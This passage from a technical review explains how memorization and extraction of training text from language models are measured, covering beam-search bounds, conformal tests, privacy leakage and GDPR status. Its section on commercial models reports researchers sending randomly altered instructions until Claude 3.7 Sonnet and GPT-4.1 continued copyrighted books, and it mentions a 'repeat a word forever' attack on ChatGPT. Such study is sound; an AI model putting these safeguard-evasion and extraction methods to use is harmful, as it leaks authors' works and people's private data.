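The denominator is the lower bound from the search. A share of 100% means the search found only the exact text, and 0% means it found only near-duplicates. For the earlier *Gatsby* passage with Llama 1 13B, the share is 0.1431 / 0.7155, or 20%.

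The median share among extractable passages differs greatly between experiments, and so does its trend with model size:

- **Enron emails, Pythia.** The median rises steeply, from 4.69% at 1B to 38.82% at 2.8B, 49.77% at 6.9B and 61.94% at 12B.
- **Wikipedia, OLMo 2.** The median is only 0.03% at 7B and rises slightly with size. Nearly half of the passages extractable from the 7B model have a share of zero.
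- ***The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2.** The median is 27.53% at 7B and falls substantially by 70B.

The median verbatim share can fall even when larger models reproduce the exact text more often. For example, if the probability of reproducing a passage exactly rises from 0.02 to 0.3 while the total rises from 0.04 to 0.9, the verbatim share falls from 50% to 33%, although exact copies become 15 times as common.

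The set of extractable passages also changes with model size. *Gatsby* has 240 at 7B and 4,324 at 70B, so passages that only the largest model reproduces dominate the 70B median. The median share for those passages alone is 12.9%. Cooper and colleagues attribute the overall decline to these added passages, and the 12.9% supports this, but they don't report how the share changed for passages that were extractable at every size.

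The shares are approximate. If the search misses near-duplicates, the share is too high because the denominator is too small. If it drops the exact text, the share is zero even when the model sometimes generates that text. Teacher forcing would correct the second error with almost no extra computation.

### Explanations that nobody has tested

Exact and near copies make up different proportions of the risk in different experiments, but the reason is unclear because each kind of text was tested on a different family of models. The opposite trends could come from the text, the training data, the training method or a combination.

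Cooper and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may have learned *Gatsby* from several editions with different spelling and punctuation, or may have learned which small variations are natural in English. Either would spread probability over many versions of a sentence. The model's correction of "whe" to "when" fits both explanations. A researcher could tell them apart by training one model on a single edition and another on several, then comparing their verbatim shares.

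For the emails, they suggest that larger models memorize the exact text more consistently, while smaller ones memorize it less precisely. They also suggest that the high extraction rate may reflect duplicates, because the Enron collection repeats many emails and The Pile includes it without removing the repeats. Pythia 12B's near-verbatim rate on emails is about four times that of OLMo 2 13B on Wikipedia (7.80% against 1.88%). Lee and colleagues' experiment with C4 makes duplication a plausible cause, but no one has trained Pythia on a deduplicated Enron collection to measure how much duplication affects these totals.

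### How much the search settings matter

Widening the beam changed little in the tests on *Winnie the Pooh* described earlier, including for exact copies. With Llama 2 70B, teacher forcing gave the correct count of 668 passages whose exact text reached the cutoff. The search found 658 of these at a beam width of 20, 664 at 30 and 665 at 40, apart from small differences due to rounding.

Dropping candidates outside a Levenshtein tolerance of 5 during the search increased the number of passages found more than widening the beam did. On the same book and model, the basic search found 895 near-verbatim extractable passages, while the variant that drops these candidates found 962, or 7% more, in about 10% less time. Doubling the beam width added only another 3%.

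The improvement isn't guaranteed, because freeing space in the beam can let in candidates that later displace a good one. But in these tests the variant always found at least as many extractable passages as the basic search. Since the Wikipedia and Enron experiments used the basic search, their near-verbatim rates are probably somewhat too low compared with those for the novels.

One run of the variant at a tolerance of 5 also gives nearly complete results for smaller tolerances. At a tolerance of 1, for example, it found 749 passages, while a run designed for that tolerance found 763. Searches based on Hamming distance found fewer near-verbatim passages, as expected, because Hamming distance treats added and missing tokens more strictly.

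### BLEU as an alternative to edit distance

Cooper and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on counting token edits. They took the outputs of the basic search on *Winnie the Pooh* and added up the probabilities of all continuations with a BLEU score of at least 0.75, the threshold that Ippolito and colleagues had used for single outputs. The table gives the number of extractable passages, out of 6,152:

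| What counts as a match | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text only | 23 | 47 | 624 |
| Levenshtein distance of at most 5 | 36 | 64 | 895 |
| BLEU score of at least 0.75 | 41 | 71 | 1,012 |

At 70B, BLEU found 13% more passages than Levenshtein distance. Of these passages, 889 passed with both measures, 123 only with BLEU, and six only with Levenshtein distance. BLEU also found no passages in *The People's Dictator*.

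When Cooper and colleagues read the outputs behind these disagreements, they judged all of them nearly identical to the original. The 123 mostly had different line breaks or punctuation styles, which can take many token edits without changing the words. Some had Levenshtein distances between 6 and 15 and a total probability above 0.5, so the five-edit limit would exclude a recognizable copy that the model would produce more than half the time. The other six had different capitalization in Milne's invented words, or small changes such as a double hyphen in place of a dash. These few edits break up enough word sequences to lower the BLEU score.

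Both measures miss some copying. In a handful of cases, the model's output was far from the target suffix but closely matched a different part of the same book. Some earlier studies avoid this problem by searching the whole training set for each output, but the index they use to speed up the search finds only exact copies.

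## Telling memorized text from predictable text

The near-verbatim probability measures how often a model produces a text. Extraction also requires that the model learned the text in training, and a high probability alone doesn't show that it did. A capable model can continue a list that counts from 1 to 40, a repeated phrase, or legal boilerplate whether or not it has seen that text before.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues separate memorized text from predictable text with a *matched comparison*. They score training texts and similar non-training texts in the same way, and call a training text memorized only if its score is higher than predictability alone would explain. This rule has a known error rate, whereas earlier studies used non-training text as an informal check.

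### Prompts that contain the answer

The simplest way to get a misleading result is to ask the model to repeat text from its prompt. Cooper and colleagues gave the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and asked it to repeat them word for word. It succeeded for 70.1% of these articles and for 70.6% of 3,000 articles written after its training. A tester who used only the training articles could mistake the 70.1% for an extraction rate.

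Carlini and colleagues noticed this problem in their GPT-2 paper and avoided it by using only short prompts. A matched comparison can also use longer prompts, because copying from the prompt raises both groups' scores equally.

Leaks can also be less obvious. A 2024 method counts a quotation as memorized if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Using a slightly relaxed version of this criterion, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained. The prompt for Brunson's sentence was only one token shorter than the sentence and contained several of its words. The method therefore can't show that Llama 2 memorized the Gretzky line, though the model may well have.

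### Matches that are too short

Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that both problems affect a recent claim about copyrighted books. The claim comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and two other models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. For each excerpt of 300 to 500 words, the researchers prompted the model with a detailed summary about half as long and drew 100 outputs. They then counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book.

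This procedure generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so common five-word phrases will often match by chance. The summaries in the prompts also give the model names, events and distinctive phrases. The researchers discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still build a match from shorter pieces of the summary.

Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. But the researchers didn't repeat the procedure on non-training books, so nobody knows how much of the 85–90% comes from chance or from the prompts. The evidence therefore doesn't support the figure, though the models may still have memorized a large part of these books.

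### Which texts count as training text

A matched comparison needs texts that the model hasn't seen. A recent article may not qualify, because it can reuse older text, as the one about a Philippine provincial board did. The reused text may also have a few words changed.

Cooper and colleagues therefore define membership in the training data using the same kind of near-match set as the near-verbatim probability. A text is a *member* at tolerance ε if the training data contains a sequence of the same length within distance ε of it, and a *non-member* otherwise. For example, at a tolerance of 5, a 50-token passage that differs from a training passage by one substituted token is a member.

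If a text passes the test at tolerance ε, that is evidence only that the model memorized the text or a near-duplicate of it.

### The conformal test

A *conformal test* judges a new observation by its rank among comparable ones. To test whether a model memorized a particular text, called the candidate, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding scheme and the score, such as p_z or the lower bound from beam search. Also choose the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α.
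2. Select N non-members by the same rule as the candidate. These are the *controls*.
3. Score the candidate and all the controls.
4. Compute the candidate's p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

5. If the p-value is at most α, conclude that the model memorized the candidate. Otherwise, draw no conclusion.

With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, the results near the cutoff are:

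| Controls that score at least as high | p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5,001 = 0.0002 | Memorized |
| 2 | 3/5,001 = 0.0006 | Memorized |
| 4 | 5/5,001 = 0.00099980 | Memorized |
| 5 | 6/5,001 = 0.0012 | None |

The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest control score, and a candidate passes only if it scores higher. In general, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down.

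This limits false positives. If the candidate is a non-member that the tester selected in the same way as the controls, its score is another draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 5,001. The probability that it ranks in the top five and passes is therefore 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only lower this probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed.

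The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. Even a candidate that beats all 5,000 controls has a p-value of 0.0002, so a tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 controls.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. With the settings above, the threshold's actual false-positive rate lies between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of such sets. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tested 5,000 non-members would wrongly call about five of them memorized on average.

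### Results for Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

They started with greedy decoding, which gives all the reproduced suffixes of a given length the same score and therefore the same p-value. This p-value is the *false-positive floor*, the rate at which the test would flag non-members:

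| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

At 10 tokens, predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. At 50 tokens, even an estimate of 5% is too high, because the floor comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control contained text from before the cutoff.

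A tester can choose the probability threshold to suit the false-positive rate they will accept. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. The usual cutoff of 0.001 is therefore far too low for the 10-token suffixes and more than 100 times higher than necessary for the 50-token ones.

To estimate how much of a dataset a model memorized, Cooper and colleagues calculate a *calibrated memorization rate*, which is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the calibrated rate is 2.64% for 50-token suffixes and 1.06% for 10-token suffixes. The longer suffixes give stronger evidence of memorization even though the model reproduces them less often. The calibrated rate is a conservative estimate, because the model may also have memorized passages that score below the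 threshold.

The same calculation changes the comparison between model sizes. Larger models are better at predicting text, so a higher extraction rate doesn't necessarily mean more memorization. Cooper and colleagues repeated the 50-token experiment, sampling from the full distribution. At a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the calibrated rate was 2.74% for the 7B model, 3.68% for 13B and 3.70% for 32B, so the two larger models were nearly equal. At a target of 10%, the rate rose clearly with size, from 15.78% for 7B to 19.82% for 13B and 23.22% for 32B.

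### What the guarantee depends on

The controls have to be *exchangeable* with the candidate, meaning that if the candidate were a non-member, its score would not distinguish it from the controls. They should come from the same kind of source as the candidate and have the same format and length. If the controls are less predictable than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the false positive rate will exceed α.

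The controls must also be text the model was not trained on. If some come from the training data, the model may have memorized them, which raises the threshold and hides real memorization. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. Removing those 12 raised the calibrated rate at the strictest false-positive rate, 0.02%, from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Good controls don't always exist. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in the training data of every large model, and Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there are no new ones to compare them with. A tester could use recent mysteries by other writers, but should report how much those differ from Conan Doyle's stories.

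Even with good controls, the false-positive rate is an average over all texts of the tested kind, so a test can meet it while still wrongly flagging rare, predictable texts. For example, a model could continue a list of Roman numerals without having seen it, and the list would probably pass a threshold set mainly by ordinary prose. So it's worth reading a passage with a low p-value before concluding that the model memorized it.

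### Thresholds for single books

A publisher or a court may want to know how much of one book a model memorized. The conformal test doesn't apply here, because a book's passages aren't a random sample from a population, and neighbouring passages share most of their text. Instead, Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama 3.1's training data with books the same authors published after its training cutoff.

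As in the earlier study of books, they computed p_z for overlapping 50-token suffixes throughout each book. The highest value in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, became the threshold for the older one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, where coverage is again the share of the book that passes:

| Training book | Control book | Threshold | Coverage at the threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
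|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | Almost none | Almost none |

A 50-token suffix reaches 10^−27 if its tokens have an average probability of about 0.29. No passage of the new *Hunger Games* novel's own prose was that predictable. A suffix just above the threshold is far too improbable to obtain by sampling, but its probability is still evidence that the model memorized it. Only one passage from *Killer Instinct* passed its threshold, although the book was in the training data.

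The control books needed cleaning first, because they quote older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and *The Hunger Games*. The threshold depends on a single highest score, so one famous quotation could push it close to 1. Cooper and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring passages and used Claude to search the web for earlier sources, one passage at a time. They removed a passage from the control book only after a person had checked the match.

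The training books still included quotations, so some of the coverage of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, which quotes well-known speeches, may come from text that the model learned elsewhere.

Each of these thresholds is the highest score in one control book, so its false-positive rate is unknown. The thresholds differ by a factor of a million between authors, so another control book could have given a quite different value. But coverage doesn't depend heavily on the exact threshold. Raising it by a factor of 100,000 lowers coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* by only 13 percentage points.

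### Thresholds for summed probabilities

Accepting near-duplicates also raises the total probability of text that was not in the training data. Suppose that each correct token in a 50-token non-training passage has probability 0.7, and that the model returns to the text after any wrong token. The exact text has a probability of 0.000000018, far below the Wikipedia threshold of 0.0000089. At a tolerance of 5, the total is about 0.0007, or 80 times that threshold. A tester who compared this total with a threshold for exact text would wrongly conclude that the model had memorized the passage.

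The controls therefore need the same distance, tolerance, decoding scheme and search as the candidates. The test uses only the ranks of the scores, so a lower bound from beam search works as a score even if it is well below the true total. But if the tester used a wider beam only for the candidates, or added the probability of the exact continuation when the search missed it only to their totals, their scores would be inflated relative to the controls.

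In the book experiments, counting near matches had little effect on the thresholds. Cooper and colleagues recalculated them with the beam search and a Levenshtein tolerance of 5. The threshold for *The Hunger Games* rose from 10^−27 to 10^−26, and the one for *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed at 10^−24.

The p-value formula also helps judge the earlier near-duplicate experiments, in which Cooper and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.001. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, five of the 5,000 controls reached the cutoff, so the false-positive floor is 6/5,001, or 0.12%, against an extraction rate of 2.57%. For Pythia 12B on emails, none of the 2,000 controls reached it, so the floor is 1/2,001, or 0.05%, against an extraction rate of 7.80%. If the controls are well matched, predictability can explain only a small part of the measured extraction in both cases. The match is less certain for the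 emails.

The formula doesn't apply to *The Great Gatsby*, because the control passages overlap and come from a single book by another author. Still, none of them matched, so it is unlikely that the model was merely predicting Fitzgerald's prose.

### Can a model reproduce text it never saw?

Plaintiffs have used a model's output as evidence that a developer trained on their work. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments that seem to weaken such evidence.

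In the first, they trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave the model the first half of 50-token sequences and collected the sequences whose second half it reproduced by greedy decoding. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences.

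A stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. This removed nearly a third of the training data, but the new model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues searched the original data for close variants of randomly chosen completions, and found near-duplicates of every completion they checked. Many came from website templates, such as a genealogy site that uses the same paragraph for every surname. After the stricter filter, most of the remaining completions were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing distinctive text without a similar source. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

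Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates of training text are members, so completing them is evidence of memorization. They give the same reply to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), which argues that common definitions of memorization can't tell whether a model memorized a string or generalized well. They add that the failure of one extraction procedure doesn't invalidate another with proper controls.

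The reply explains most of the 40%, but it depends on the tolerance. A template that repeats a surname several times could differ from its nearest copy by more than five tokens and so count as a non-member. The Roman numerals are predictable text, which matched controls can detect only if they include similar lists.

The two sides also disagree less than the reply suggests. Liu and colleagues mainly criticize definitions of membership based on shared runs of tokens. A draft page in the slides for Liu (2025), *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes completion as strong evidence of membership. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, is an author of both papers.

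The second experiment by Liu and colleagues is harder to answer. They took recent texts that the models couldn't have seen and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 scrambled copies of each. In one version, random tokens replaced about half of the original tokens, at different positions in each copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then completed the original text exactly.

Every scrambled copy was far more than five edits away from the original, so the original is a non-member under Cooper and colleagues' definition. Yet it would almost certainly pass their test, because the model now gives it a much higher probability than ordinary unseen text. The model learned the text from its training data, but in a form that a search for near-duplicates would miss.

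This requires someone to scramble the text deliberately, and Liu and colleagues didn't find it in ordinary web data. Without such tampering, if a long and distinctive text scores well above matched controls, that is strong evidence that the training data contained it or a close copy. If someone may have disguised the data, the same result shows only that information about the text reached the model.

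## What the lower bound says about privacy leakage

If a model memorized a passage, the lower bound from beam search shows how easily someone who holds the prefix can get the rest. Suppose the bound is L. Anyone who samples from that prefix, under the decoding scheme that the tester used, will get a near match at least a fraction L of the time. Higher probabilities require fewer attempts, so putting L into the formula for repeated attempts gives the most that anyone would need:

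| Lower bound (L) | Minimum leak rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of a near match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.863 | 6 in 7 | At most 2 |
| 0.086 | 1 in 12 | At most 34 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | At most 299 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | At most 2,995 |

The first two rows use the highest and average bounds for the *Gatsby* passages that Cooper and colleagues could extract from Llama 2 70B only through near matches.

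These lower bounds can be used to show that a limit on queries is too loose. For example, if a service allows 500 queries a day and the bound is 0.01 per query, a single user will almost certainly get the passage within a day. The bounds can't be used to show that a limit is strict enough, because the true total may be much higher.

Chen and Shokri expect the attacker to have a partly leaked document, or one that masks personal details. A redacted court filing, for example, still shows the words before each blacked-out name. The attacker also has to recognize the right answer. They can test a card number or call a phone number, but many private facts can't be checked this way, and then the best guess is the most frequent output. For the *Gatsby* passage under Llama 1 13B, that would be the greedy continuation, which has one wrong token.

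### What the bound leaves out

The bound leaves out other prompts, which may work better, as well as the continuations that the search dropped. Longer prefixes nearly doubled the share of passages that Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-J, and some attacks need no prefix. Ahmed and colleagues mention an attack on an earlier version of ChatGPT, in which a request to repeat a word such as "poem" forever led it to output unrelated training text. The bound for one prefix is still a valid minimum for an attacker who can choose among prompts, because they could choose that prefix.

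The bound applies only to the decoding scheme used to compute it, and it misses text that only other schemes can produce. If the first digit of a phone number ranks 41st among possible next tokens, with a probability of 0.005, top-40 sampling never generates the number, while sampling from the full distribution produces that digit once in 200 attempts on average.

The bound also doesn't cover text after the target suffix, such as a phone number at the end of a long email. An attacker can reach that text by feeding each output back in as context, as Cooper and colleagues did with *Harry Potter*. Suppose the number is six 50-token pieces away and the model reproduces each piece with probability 0.5. Sampling all six at once succeeds in one of 64 attempts on average. But an attacker who can check each piece and resample the wrong ones needs only 12 pieces on average.

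### Extraction within a query budget

A passage can be memorized and still be practically impossible to sample. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. They fix an extraction procedure, a query budget n and a failure tolerance δ, and call a passage *extractably memorized* if it meets two conditions:

1. Its score is above the threshold set by matched non-training text.
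2. The procedure generates it within n queries with probability at least 1 − δ, either by sampling or by another decoding method of similar cost.

With n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, sampling meets the second condition if the probability per query is at least 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000), or about 0.00003. This is roughly a thirtieth of the usual cutoff of 0.001.

Whether it is harder for a suffix to count as memorized or to be generated depends on the text. For the 10-token Wikipedia suffixes, the memorization threshold was 0.95, so a suffix with a probability of 0.5 doesn't count as memorized even though it takes five queries to generate. For *The Da Vinci Code* under Llama 3.1 70B, the threshold was 10^−21. A suffix at that level counts as memorized, but generating it would take about 3 × 10^21 queries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

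Cooper and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* meets each standard. The near-match column uses the beam search with a Levenshtein tolerance of 5:

| Share of the book covered | Exact text | Near matches (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 100,000 queries | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Above the memorization threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |

The model memorized more than two-thirds of the book, but sampling would produce exact copies of only about an eighth of it within a budget of 100,000 queries. Even that assumes that each prefix gets its own budget and that the person sampling already has the 50 tokens before each suffix. Cooper and colleagues chose this budget as an illustration, and a different one would give different percentages.

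Counting near matches increases coverage in the first row and seems to reduce it in the second, although the true near-verbatim total is never below the exact probability. The apparent reduction occurs because teacher forcing gives the exact text's probability however small it is, whereas the search can drop the text partway through. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 10^−15 has an average token probability of only about 0.5, so at some point 20 other candidates may well outrank it. The search then drops it and may find no near matches either.

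The 51.5% figure is therefore an underestimate. If the exact text were added back wherever the search dropped it, near-match coverage would rise to at least 68.5% at the same threshold.

### Attackers who have the weights

For an open-weight model, an attacker can run the beam search instead of sampling. Cooper and colleagues tried this on *The Da Vinci Code*, at a cost of about 20 samples per prefix:

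| Outputs considered for each prefix | Exact coverage | Near-match coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable one | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| The 20 most probable | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| All 800 | 10.4% | 17.1% |

Most of the near-match coverage comes from the single most probable output, so the attacker often wouldn't have to choose among 800 candidates. The search also found near matches, covering 2.3% of the book, that 100,000 samples would probably miss. A query limit doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker runs the model on their own hardware.

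Attackers can also use the model to check guesses. Hayes and colleagues describe an older test that uses a *canary*, a unique sequence that researchers insert into the training data. The test ranks possible values of the canary by the probability the model assigns to each, and counts how many guesses an attacker would need to find the true one.

A low near-verbatim probability doesn't protect a secret with few possible values. Suppose an attacker knows all the text around a four-digit PIN, and the model gives the text a probability of 10^−8 with the true PIN and 10^−10 with any other PIN. The attacker would need about 300 million samples for a 95% chance of generating the true text. Scoring all 10,000 possible PINs by teacher forcing takes only 10,000 forward passes, and the true PIN has the highest probability.

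### From a similar text to a private fact

The near-match set contains texts that resemble the original, but privacy often depends on one fact in the text. Changing a digit in a phone number adds as much edit distance as changing a comma.

A model could reproduce an email exactly every time, except for the last digit of a phone number, which it picks at random. Every output would be within one edit of the original, so the near-verbatim probability would be 1, but only one output in ten would have the right number. An attacker could learn every digit except the last from the outputs, which would leave ten numbers to try.

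A single wrong digit may not protect an identity number much, even if its position is unknown. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, but if an output has exactly one wrong digit, only 9 × 9 = 81 values remain.

The near-verbatim probability can also leave out paraphrases that reveal the secret. If the email contains "Alice's number is 555-6789" and the model rewrites everything except the number, the output may be dozens of edits from the original and so not be counted, although it reveals the number. A distance based on meaning might include such outputs, but Cooper and colleagues note that it's hard to design one that distinguishes memorization from generalization. This is partly why researchers use simple distances with low tolerances.

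For a known secret, a tester can avoid the problem by adding up only the continuations that contain it:

disclosure bound = Σ Pr(v | prefix), over all returned continuations v that contain the sensitive tokens

The proof for near matches also shows that this sum is a valid lower bound, though none of the experiments described here used it.

Suppose the search returns four relevant continuations for an email with the phone number 555-6789:

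| Number in the output | Rest of the output | Probability | Within 5 edits | Contains the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555-6789 | Exact | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 555-6789 | A comma missing | 0.08 | Yes | Yes |
| 555-6780 | Exact | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| 555-6789 | Completely reworded | 0.03 | No | Yes |

The lower bound is 0.38 on the near-verbatim probability and 0.21 on the probability of disclosure. To bound disclosure, the tester should use the basic search, because the variant that drops candidates outside the tolerance would discard the reworded email.

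The tester still has to decide what counts as the secret. "555 6789" reveals the same number with different tokens, and an output could contain the number but attribute it to someone else. A model may also correctly guess some facts it hasn't memorized, such as a common blood type. Testing the same kind of prompt on people who aren't in the training data would help show how often it does so. Hayes and colleagues recommend measuring sensitive targets separately, but they tested only phone numbers, and only to study repetition.

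### Blocking only exact copies

A service might block any output that exactly matches the training text. For the *Gatsby* passage under Llama 1 13B, the search found a near-verbatim probability of 0.7155, including 0.1431 for the exact text. Blocking the exact text leaves at least 0.5724, so more than half of all attempts would still produce a near-copy. If the service replaces each blocked output with a new sample, the share rises to at least 0.5724 / (1 − 0.1431), or about two-thirds.

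For some passages, such as the "honeycomb" one from *Winnie the Pooh*, the search found only near-copies, so the filter might have nothing to block.

Filters that block shorter runs would catch more copies. A 50-token copy with five substituted tokens has 45 correct tokens in at most six runs, so at least one run is eight tokens or longer. Blocking every eight-token match would stop all copies of this kind, but it would also block many ordinary phrases.

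### Why the bound doesn't measure differential privacy

A developer who wants to promise that little will leak needs an upper limit on how much can leak. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, provides one by limiting how much any single training record can affect the trained model. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, suggest it as a possible way to keep users from accessing personal data.

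Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness. In its simplest form, differential privacy with parameter λ requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

Pr(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^λ × Pr(M(D′) is in S)

Most papers call this parameter ε, but λ avoids confusion with the tolerance.

The guarantee covers every attack that uses the trained model, including attacks not yet invented. An attack's chance of success can be at most e^λ times what it would be if the model had been trained without the record. This factor is about 2.7 when λ = 1 and nearly 3,000 when λ = 8, so the guarantee is much weaker at the larger value.

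The near-verbatim probability of a passage in one model doesn't measure λ, because λ covers every possible record and compares the results of training with and without it. A low probability for one prefix doesn't rule out other attacks. The probability may also be high because the text is predictable or because other records contain copies of it. If ten records contain the same text, the guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e^(10λ) when all ten are removed.

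A tester can design an experiment in which a high probability would disprove a claimed privacy guarantee. Suppose the tester puts a random nine-digit number in a single training record. Without that record, a model would produce the number with an average probability of at most one in a billion. Under a guarantee with λ = 8, the record could raise this average to about three in a million. If the trained model gave the number a probability of 0.5, the claimed guarantee would almost certainly be false, but a low probability wouldn't confirm the guarantee.

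### Models that hide their probabilities

The beam search requires next-token probabilities and control over decoding, which commercial services usually don't provide. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured how much text they could recover from four commercial models in August and September 2025.

Researchers gave each model the opening of a book, typically a sentence or two, with an instruction to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 followed this instruction. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction, with scrambled words or odd characters, until one worked. They then repeatedly asked for more text without supplying any more of the book.

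To measure the result, they joined matching runs of words separated by small gaps and discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

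Each figure is the share of the book's words that one run recovered. It doesn't show how often another run would succeed, so it isn't a leak rate. The figures also can't be used to rank the models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly report the best run for each model and book, and they used different settings for each model. For most of the books they tried, they recovered 10% or less of the words.

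The experiment shows that safeguards on commercial models didn't reliably prevent extraction. It gives little information about private data, because a famous book probably appears many times in the training data, while a private email may appear only once.

A tester could estimate a commercial model's leak rate by sampling, and the estimate would include the effect of any filters. But sampling takes thousands of queries for each passage near the 0.001 cutoff. Some services reveal part of the distribution. Chen and Shokri assume an interface that returns log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens, which they describe as commercial practice. Such an interface could support a beam search with k = 20 if it also let the user choose the start of the model's reply.

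### Whether a model is itself personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nolte and colleagues argue that a language model is personal data if someone could, by means reasonably likely to be used, extract information from it that identifies a person. Developers would then need a legal basis to share the weights, and people could ask to see the information about them or have it deleted. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

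The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argue that training turns personal data into abstract probability weights, and the Danish authority compares a model to a statistical report. Nolte and colleagues reply that the storage format doesn't matter, since an MP3 file can also be personal data. They also point out that users can query a model, but not a statistical report, with a person's name.

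To show that models store personal data, researchers edited GPT-J's answer to a question about the US president's surname from "Trump" to "Macron". When they rephrased the question, the model still answered "Trump". This illustrates how hard it is to delete a fact from a model, but it is weaker evidence about private individuals, because so many web pages name the president.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates how EU countries apply the GDPR, takes a position between the two. Its opinion, EDPB (2024), is that authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data ("including probabilistic" extraction) must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries. Both assessments must consider all means someone is reasonably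 likely to use.

A lower bound can disprove a claim of anonymity but can't prove one, even when the bound is zero. If a model reproduces a passage containing someone's home address at least one time in ten, the likelihood of extraction is too high to call insignificant. Near matches also count, since Nolte and colleagues note that partly incorrect information can still identify someone.

According to the French regulator CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, a developer who concludes that the GDPR doesn't apply must document that the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant, in most cases with results from attack tests. A beam search over passages with personal details could be one such test, alongside sampling and attacks with other prompts.

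The law may change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position would also explicitly allow developers to process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of a legitimate interest, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, before the two sides negotiate a final text.
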